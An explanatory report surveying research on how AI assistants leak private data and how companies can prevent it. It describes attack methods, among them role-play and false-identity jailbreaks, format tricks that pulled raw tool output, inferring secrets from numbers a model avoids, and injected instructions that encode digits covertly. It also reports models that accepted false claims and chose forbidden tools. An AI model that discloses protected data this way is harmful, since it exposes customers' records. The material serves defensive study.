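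Fazlija and colleagues fine-tuned the two Qwen models in the access-rights table on 30,897 correct answers collected in the 2025 study, three quarters of which included the reasoning that led to the answer. Their method needs little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The 8B model's refusal rate for unauthorised requests rose from 14.5% to 56.7%, and its overall score rose by 21.7 percentage points.

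Some of that improvement probably came from formatting. The published grades for the original 8B model add up to only 88% of its answers, compared with 98% after training, so the trained model seems to have given fewer answers that the grader couldn't classify. The share of answers graded as leaks or wrongful refusals fell from 26.9% to 16.8%, which is a smaller but still substantial improvement.

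Training also had drawbacks. The 14B model answered 98.8% of supervisors' legitimate requests before training and 84.5% afterwards. The 8B model's score on a general reasoning test fell by 9.3 points. The new test used different employees but the same access rule and kinds of question, so it didn't test whether the models would follow another company's rule. Even the better fine-tuned model mishandled about two thirds of the false identity claims.

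Even if the assistant refuses every question, an attacker can sometimes guess the value from other facts. Fazlija and colleagues measure an attacker's advantage as (*P* − 1/*G*) / (1 − 1/*G*), where *P* is the chance of naming the right value and *G* is the number of possible values. Suppose there are four salary bands, and an attacker who knows someone's job title can pick the right one 70% of the time. The attacker's advantage is then (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.6 without any help from the assistant. Guessing is much less of a risk for a phone number, because knowing a customer's name and plan barely helps an attacker guess the last seven digits.

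They also derive an upper limit on the advantage from differential privacy, a training method that restricts how much any single record can influence a model. This method protects training records but doesn't stop a model from copying a number that a database has just placed in its context.

### MD-Shield

Qin and colleagues found that a model's most common excuse for complying in role-play was that it had to stay true to its character. Their defence, MD-Shield, teaches the model to notice this argument in its own reasoning, reject it and refuse in character. A model playing a thief, for example, might turn down a job out of professional pride.

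To build the training data, they had GPT-4 rewrite cases in which a model had complied. In each new example, the model acknowledged the character's impulse to comply, checked whether the request could cause real harm, and then refused in a way that fitted the role. They kept 180 of these examples and mixed in harmless role-play so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse every character. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and compared it with two other models trained to reason about safety. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with.

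| Test | Original Qwen3-8B | MD-Shield | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases, familiar characters | 25.8% | 8.6% | 10.9% | 5.0% |
| New characters | 7.8% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Persuasive requests | 40.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Attacks collected online | 14.2% | 4.8% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Role-play requests from SORRY-Bench | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

The drop on persuasive requests is encouraging because it came from only 180 targeted examples. The result for new characters is much weaker evidence, since with 16 characters and five tasks each, the difference between 7.8% and 4.4% is about three cases.

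RealSafe-R1, which was trained on about 15,000 examples, complied less often than MD-Shield on four of the five tests. MD-Shield's main advantage was staying in character, for which it scored 0.91 on SORRY-Bench, compared with 0.70 for RealSafe-R1 and 0.43 for STAR-1. That advantage would matter to a game company, but a phone company would be satisfied with a support assistant that breaks character.

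None of these tests involved a protected value, and the method may not transfer to one because MD-Shield trains the model to go ahead with purely fictional requests, such as describing a magic spell. The stranger who asks for a scene with a careless clerk wants the assistant to treat the request as purely fictional. A version for private data would need training examples in which a fictional story would reveal a real record.

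### Ranking the operator above the user

A training set can't include every story that a stranger might tell. Developers therefore also train models to apply a general ranking of instructions, like the one in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define how such a ranking works. The model starts with the set of all possible answers, *B*₀, and goes through the sources of instructions from most to least trusted. If source *i* permits the answers in set *C*ᵢ, then:

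*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the phone company forbids giving numbers to unverified users, and a stranger orders the assistant to reply with a number. The assistant can't follow both instructions, so it ignores the stranger's. If the stranger instead asks for a reply in French, the assistant can follow both by refusing in French.

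The training tasks are simple so that failures come from following the wrong instruction rather than from difficulty. Several require the model not to reveal personal information or any part of a PIN or password. A second model, which has no safety training, writes the attacks. It tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, sees whether it worked and revises it. To discourage blanket refusal, other tasks contain a password that the operator has declared not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal it.

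Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini this way. Its success rate against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. On TensorTrust, a test based on an online game about guarding an access code, it rose from 76% to 91% when the rule was in the developer's message. Its score on TensorTrust requests that the rules allowed barely changed, from 91% to 90%. OpenAI says the model kept its overall usefulness, though its win rate against the older model o1 in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

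Newer models provide the strongest evidence that training can work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks in which a user tried to override higher-priority instructions. Its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content was 99.79%, up from 96.23%. Astra also refused at high rates in separate jailbreak tests, where half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of training. This suggests it learned more than a list of familiar attacks. In Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' independent test, Astra was one of the fifty models that never revealed the secret code.

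Even at a failure rate of 0.01%, an attacker who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The 99.99% figure also covers attempts to override instructions in general, so it can't serve as a leak rate for secrets. Attackers have defeated published defences by adapting to them. GPT-5 mini's 88.2% score against people who adapted their attacks may therefore be a more useful warning than a near-perfect score on automated tests, although it comes from a smaller and older model.

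False claims are a bigger gap, because a model that believes the stranger's story about a dummy account will treat the number as a permitted answer again, leaving no conflict for the ranking to resolve. The *IH-Challenge* tasks largely avoid this problem by design. Their grading code has to work whatever the attacker writes, so the right answer depends on the operator's message and not on whether a user's claim is true.

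In the *SEA* experiment, social pressure and deception still worked against GPT-6 in 16.9% of conversations. That rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 99.99%, but it shows that a model can follow the ranking of instruction sources and still fail to detect who is lying.

### Reasoning about the rule before answering

A reasoning model can write out the rule, compare it with the request and decide. In principle, this makes its answer depend less on whether the request resembles one from training. The results so far are mixed. In PasswordEval, reasoning did little for the small Qwen models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash could also reveal the password in its reasoning.

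Prompting a model to think about safety seems to work less well than training it to do so. When Qin and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to find and reject any moral excuse before answering, its compliance with harmful requests fell from 44.3% to 35.5%. SafePath starts the model's reasoning with a short reminder about safety, but compliance on the new cases with familiar characters was higher with SafePath (33.0%) than for the original Qwen model (25.8%). MD-Shield's much larger improvement came from training on examples of the whole argument, including the step where the model rejects its excuse.

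Reasoning can also make a false claim look as if it had been checked. In an example from *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), a user said the correct password had been entered and told the model to announce that access was granted. The model reasoned that the user had already confirmed the password, looked for a rule against complying, found none and made the announcement. It broke no rule, because its system prompt contained none about passwords, and it had no secret to reveal. A support assistant that reasoned the same way would hand over the customer's number.

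The phone company can look for this in its own tests if the model's reasoning is visible. If the model relies on the user's claim to be verified, rather than on evidence such as the verified status set by the software, that is a warning sign even when the final answer is a refusal.

### When later training weakens secrecy

Companies often fine-tune a model to give it a particular tone, and this can undo some of the developer's safety training. A study led by the University of New South Wales (UNSW) tested an extreme case by training models on messages that people had written while drunk. In the university's announcement, *Researchers get AI ‘drunk’ to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots*, Mackey-Laws (2026) reported that this made models more likely to leak secrets, but the study's figures support a narrower claim.

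For *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026) collected about 63,600 such messages from Reddit and a site for embarrassing late-night texts. They fine-tuned four models, all from 2024 or earlier, and tested them on 270 short stories in which one character knows another's secret. In one task, the models answered what the character should say, and the researchers counted how often the answer revealed the secret. In another, the models judged whether sharing the secret would be acceptable.

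Fine-tuning didn't raise the rate of revealed secrets in any of the four models. The rate fell from 100% to 96% in GPT-4 and from 69% to 57% in Mistral 7B, and it stayed at 98% and 100% in the two Llama models. Three of the four started at or near 100%, so the test had almost no room to detect an increase. The clearest change was in GPT-4's judgement about sharing, where its error rate rose from 6% to 75%, meaning it became far more willing to approve disclosures it had previously rejected.

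Much of that change didn't require training. Telling GPT-4 to act drunk raised the same error rate to 54%, and telling GPT-3.5 to do so raised its rate of revealed secrets from 80% to 98%. Drunken content also wasn't essential for getting models to comply with harmful requests. When Shetty and colleagues trained the three open models on ordinary dialogue with added typing errors, the models complied with 40%, 50% and 85% of harmful requests, compared with 51%, 63% and 74% after training on drunken messages.

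The phone company might well train its assistant on thousands of friendly, informal chats from its best support staff, though probably not on drunken messages. Training on those chats could change how the model judges a disclosure even if none of them mentioned secrets. The company should repeat its leak tests on the fine-tuned version, because the developer's published scores are for the model before fine-tuning.

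## Keeping the decision to disclose outside the model

A model can't reveal a value it never receives, however persuasive the request. If a customer's phone number is in neither the weights nor the context, a stranger can get at most a guess from the phone company's assistant. Ordinary code then decides who may see the number, using facts that the stranger can't change through the conversation.

### One request, from login to answer

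Suppose a customer asks a company's chatbot why this month's bill is so high. The company can act at five points to limit what sensitive data the chatbot discloses.

The first is the identity check. When the customer logs in, the company's software attaches their account number to the session. Nothing anyone types in the chat can change that number.

Next, the assistant calls a tool to look up the account. A badly designed tool uses administrator rights to search for whatever name the model supplies. A safer one takes the account number from the session. Google's guide for Android developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, recommends that a model acting for a user have only that user's permissions.

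The software then removes the fields that the question doesn't require. The record contains charges, an address, a phone number and staff notes, but a billing question needs only the charges, so the software passes on only those. Developers should fix the list of fields in code for each tool. If the model can request any field, a stranger can try to persuade it to request the phone number.

The model drafts an answer that gives a roaming charge as the cause. Finally, an output filter checks the draft. Because the session identifies the user, the filter can block any number that doesn't belong to the logged-in account.

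Now the stranger logs in to their own account and again claims that the customer is a dummy. The lookup tool returns only the stranger's own record, so the claim doesn't get them the customer's data.

The weak point is now the login, because someone who steals the customer's password can see everything the customer can. If the assistant can also reset passwords, the stranger will try to get a reset with the same story about the dummy account, so resets also need a check that doesn't depend on the model.

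### What each control stops and what it costs

| Point of control | What it stops | What gets past it | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before data enters the context | Any story aimed at a value the model doesn't have | Protected values in places nobody labelled | The assistant can't do tasks that need the missing data |
| At a tool call | Lookups and actions outside the user's permissions | Misuse of a permitted tool | A short delay, and failed tasks if the permissions are too narrow |
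| At the output | Recognisable copies of a protected value, however the user asked | Paraphrases, unusual encodings and inference | Some wrongly blocked answers, and a wait while the filter checks each draft |
| User confirmation | Actions that the user didn't intend | A dishonest user, or one who approves out of habit | Frequent interruptions |

Asking the user to confirm a disclosure protects that user. It would have helped against BioShocking, where a web page tricked an agent into passing on its own user's credentials. It does nothing against the stranger in the phone company's chat, because the stranger is the one asked to confirm. To protect the customer, the company would have to ask the customer, for example by texting the number on file.

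OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends human approval for high-impact actions. Limiting approval to these actions seems right, because people who have to approve every step soon stop reading the requests. The software around the model should generate each request and show the exact data and its recipient, because a manipulated model might describe the action misleadingly.

### Limits on tools and on what they return

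An agent's tools determine which data it can reach, so a company can limit that access by hiding the tools the agent isn't allowed to use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with telling the model which tools it may use. The agents found their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Each of 200 tasks encouraged an agent to use a tool outside its job. In one, a user claiming to be the finance chief told an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund. The table shows how often the models chose a forbidden tool.

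| Model (2024–25) | No guidance | Written list of permitted tools | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the models could choose only from the tools on their list. The software also checks permissions again when a call arrives, in case a model names a hidden tool. Claims of higher authority worked best on Haiku, succeeding in 96% of cases without guidance and 22% with the written list.

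The other two columns probably overstate the danger, because Uppala forced the models to pick a tool every time. In a separate test where the models could decline, Haiku with the written list called no tool for 99 of 100 requests that its permitted tools couldn't fulfil.

Hiding tools had mixed effects on the models' success with 140 legitimate requests. Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the written list to 82.1% with tools hidden, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. Haiku completed less than a fifth of the requests in both cases.

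In Uppala's paper, written instructions about which tools to avoid failed 4% to 37% of the time, which is far too high for customer records. Lee and Lee cite the failure rate as 48.5% to 68.5%, and the paper's abstract gives the same impression, but that range comes from models that had no such instructions.

Hiding a tool doesn't help if the assistant needs it. The phone company's assistant has to look up accounts, and a lookup may return a whole record. Lee and Lee's main experiment, from September 2026, tested a limit on what a permitted tool returns. The tool retrieved certificates of origin, a kind of trade document, and the data owner's policy required removing the companies' identities before an agent received the data.

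In one condition, that duty existed only as written instructions to the model. In another, a gateway between the tool and the model deleted the named fields from every result. The researchers inspected the data sent to the model and found protected fields in all 105 cases with the written instructions and in none of the 105 with the gateway. Hiding forbidden tools, as Uppala had done, also let the fields through in all 105 cases, because the lookup tool was permitted.

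No model ran in those cases, so none of the 105 exposures was a leak to a user. They confirm that an instruction to a model doesn't remove anything from its context, which is nearly true by definition. The researchers also ran nine model configurations behind the same gateway. Protected fields reached the models in all 439 trials under the written duty and in none of the 439 under the enforced limit.

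Under the written duty, the models included a protected value in their final answer in 56 of 219 adversarial trials. The small Qwen3 8B accounted for 47 of those leaks, and the other eight configurations leaked in 9 of 159 trials, or about 6%. The models also disclosed a protected value in 5 of 220 ordinary trials, where the user hadn't asked for one. Under the enforced limit, no answer contained a protected value.

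With or without the limit, 219 of 220 ordinary requests succeeded. Those requests didn't need the protected fields, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the limit hinders tasks that do.

The gateway didn't protect data outside named fields. The researchers built 16 harder cases, in which the protected value appeared in free text or an attached scan, survived only as a fragment, or could be inferred from fields the policy allowed. A text search could score only seven of them, and the value reached the model in all seven. The sample is small, but the failure also follows from the design, because a rule that deletes named fields leaves everything else in place.

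Support records are full of such text. If a staff note contains "call her back on 555-0142", deleting the phone number field leaves the number in the note. The company could search notes for anything formatted like a phone number, but this would miss some numbers. It could also withhold notes from the assistant, but that would make the assistant worse at following up old complaints.

Removing fields also depends on correct labels. In a simulation of the same trade policy, Lee and Lee moved protected fields into less sensitive classes without changing the policy's text. All six changes let through requests that the policy had denied, and an automatic check that compared only the old and new policy text missed all six. The phone company should therefore review a change to a field's label as carefully as a change to the rule, and new fields should start out hidden.

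Deleting the fields took only microseconds, and rechecking permissions at each tool call added only about 20 milliseconds, or one second over a 50-step plan. Reusing each decision for five seconds removed nearly all of that delay, but the system then allowed 99 more actions after the data owner withdrew permission.

### Checking answers instead of questions

A guardrail can block every suspicious question and still fail, as a test by the security firm Quarkslab shows. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes more than 200 attempts on a client's support assistant before its launch. The first 129 asked the assistant about itself, using approaches that included role-play and disguised requests, and none succeeded.

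The testers then stopped asking for information and only specified the format of the answer. The first attempt at this failed too, but the next one worked. The assistant eventually revealed its internal structure, its tool calls, the output of its safety classifier and procedures written for support staff. It never revealed its system prompt, so a test that only checked for a secret planted there would have found no leak.

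El Yadini's published examples come from an imitation of the client's system, running on GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model. They show how the attack works but not how often it succeeds. In one example, the system answered a question about an insurance claim with an ordinary sentence. Given the same question with a different output format, it returned the tool's raw result.

The system prompt's rule depended on the model detecting forbidden questions. A question about a claim is legitimate, and asking for a particular format doesn't make it a question about the assistant's internals, so the problem appeared only in the answer. A check on the draft answer could have stopped internal material whatever the user had asked, without detecting the trick.

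Like output filtering, removing fields before the tool returned them would have limited the damage, because a raw tool result can contain only what the tool returned. El Yadini therefore goes too far in concluding that filtering the output is the only fix that holds. Output filters also have a poor record, as tests by Robust Intelligence and IMDA showed.

The phone company can build a better filter than those, because its software has a list of the values it has just loaded. Like a good test scorer, the filter can search everything the system sends out, including refusals, for those exact values and altered copies of them. The assistant can't show its answer word by word, because the user would have read most of a number before the filter recognised it.

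### Secrets inferred from ordinary answers

An output filter needs something to match, but *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, first released in August 2026, shows that an attacker can sometimes work out a secret from answers that contain no copy of it. The eight models in this study are the ones that refused all 160 direct requests.

The researchers gave each model a secret number, told it never to reveal the number, and then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of four-digit numbers. They repeated this with 1,000 different secrets for each combination of model and secret length, and trained small models to predict the secret from the answers. A real attacker could do the same in advance, since anyone can buy access to a commercial model and give it secrets of their own.

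With two-digit secrets, the best predictions were right every time for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they were right 82% of the time for Opus and 44% for Gemini. With eight digits, the best result was 41% of individual digits correct, compared with 10% by chance. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more. All these results are from the requests and prediction method that worked best for each model.

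Their explanation is that a model told to protect a number tends to avoid writing it. They measure this as

suppression = 1 − *P*(secret) / *P*(uniform),

where *P*(secret) is how often the protected number appears among the numbers the model writes, and *P*(uniform) is how often it would appear by chance. A model that never writes the number scores 1.

Suppose a model holds a two-digit secret and writes 1,000 random numbers between 00 and 99. Each number should appear about ten times. If the model always avoids its secret, an attacker can find it by looking for the missing number, because there is less than a 1% chance that any other number is missing too.

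An exact-match filter can't stop an attacker from inferring a secret number from its absence in the model's answers, because none of those answers contain it. The filter can even cause this leak, because deleting every answer that contains the number leaves the same gap even if the model doesn't avoid it. Visible blocking is worse, because it reveals that the blocked answer contained something protected.

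*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* tested the effect of filtering. The researchers searched Qwen3-8B's lists of random numbers for traces of a four-digit PIN, after throwing out every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in only one digit. From about 20 remaining lists per PIN, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, each out of 10,000 possibilities. For 36 of the 50, the right PIN was among their top five guesses.

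This method requires a copy of the model's weights, so it works only against open models. Its success also varies by model. In small checks with six PINs, it recovered one from Phi-3.5-Mini and none from OLMo-2-7B. The method in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* needs only the text of the answers, so it is more relevant to a company using a commercial model.

Phone numbers are harder to infer than PINs. With seven unknown digits, finding the gap by simple counting would take more than 100 million random numbers. The trained predictors need far less text, but they did much worse as secrets got longer. Open-ended requests revealed almost nothing. The phone company can reduce the risk by having the assistant decline to generate lists of numbers, which no customer needs, and by limiting how many messages each user can send.

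Emphatic secrecy instructions can make the problem worse. On Opus 4.6, prediction accuracy stayed at or below chance with a one-line instruction but rose to 64% of digits with a long, forceful policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked strongly regardless of the wording. These results are a good reason to keep the value out of the context altogether, though they don't justify a vaguer disclosure rule.

The same researchers also used routine texts that Opus wrote for a user to predict which facts about that user, such as a health condition, were in its memory. They detected about 64% of the facts that were present and wrongly flagged about 32% of those that weren't. The test covered one invented user, but it suggests that private facts can influence a message without appearing in it.

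Their most alarming result, the extraction of whole social security numbers from a personal agent, required an injected instruction that made the agent encode each digit in a harmless-looking feature of its text. The attack recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini. Gemini never wrote the number openly, so an exact-match filter would have caught nothing. Opus wrote it out in 69 of its 70 trials while working on the encoding, and a filter on all its output could have stopped those.

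### What OWASP and the NCSC advise

The official advice is mostly consistent with these experiments. In its guidance on system prompts, OWASP rules out leaving authorisation to the model and recommends using separate agents, each with as few privileges as possible, for tasks that need different levels of access. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* recommends giving each user and process only the data it needs, and redacting confidential content before the model processes it. For tools, OWASP wants the system that receives a request to check it against policy every time.

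These entries come from the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of risks. OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August. Prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doesn't expect a complete fix for prompt injection inside the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by the NCSC in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent the older attack by sending the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way.

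David C therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that outsiders may always be able to trick into using its powers for them. He advises assuming that this will happen and using ordinary code to limit the damage. For example, he recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. At the phone company, the assistant would lose access to other customers' records as soon as it read the stranger's message.

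He also warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since attackers can always reword a request, and against products that promise to stop prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. Training has improved since then, but GPT-6 Astra still has a small failure rate, which fits the NCSC's argument that training makes successful attacks less likely but doesn't rule them out.

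These recommendations are expert advice, and neither body reports how much each step reduces leaks. They are still well founded, because the central one, checking permissions in code, works the same way whether or not the attacker manages to manipulate the model.

### When the assistant has to read private data

Withholding all private data from the model would be safe, but many assistants are useless without it. A model can't summarise a medical record it hasn't seen, or find a free afternoon in a calendar it can't open. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* makes this point about personal agents, whose whole value depends on access to emails, documents and credentials.

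An assistant rarely needs all the data it could have, so the company can first limit whose data it reads. If the context contains only what the current user may see, persuading the model can't reveal anything that user isn't allowed to know. A customer can still ask the assistant which number the company has on file for them, but a stranger's session never loads that number.

Many tasks also use a value that the model doesn't need to read. To text the customer a bill, the assistant can call a tool that takes the account from the session and looks up the phone number. To write a letter, it can use a placeholder that the software later replaces with the address. If the company wants to verify a caller by the last four digits of their phone number, code can compare what the caller types with the record and return to the model only whether they match. The code must also limit the number of tries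 so that a stranger can't keep guessing until the digits match.

These substitutes don't suit every task. A model can't notice that two customers have confusingly similar addresses if it sees only placeholders, and it can't summarise a doctor's letter with the diagnosis removed. In those cases, the company can restrict where the output goes. A summary that only the patient's doctor can open is much less dangerous than the same summary in an agent that can email anyone.

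Personal agents are the hardest case because they read private data and outsiders' messages together and can act. Unlike the user, the sender of an incoming email isn't entitled to everything in the agent's context. Under the NCSC's rule, the agent should lose access to the user's private files while it handles that email. It could then draft a reply in a fresh context that contains only what the reply needs, which would also limit what the recipient could infer. An agent that has to read an invoice, check it against the user's bank records and pay it can't work this way throughout, so the user should confirm the payment and the recipient.

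Some employees need access to almost any record. Suppose the phone company gives its support staff an assistant that can look up all one million customers. The software can open only one record at a time, require an open support ticket for that customer, and stop after 100 lookups a day. If someone tricks the assistant or steals an employee's login, they can get at most 100 records that day instead of a million. On a busy day, staff may reach the cap and have to ask a supervisor to raise it.

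The company also needs logs of who asked, which records the assistant opened and what it returned. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so a series of failed tool calls can give early warning. But the logs will contain the same private data, and the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Artificial intelligence sensitive information disclosure* warns that they can become a new source of leaks. The phone company can log that the assistant opened a customer's phone number without logging the number itself.
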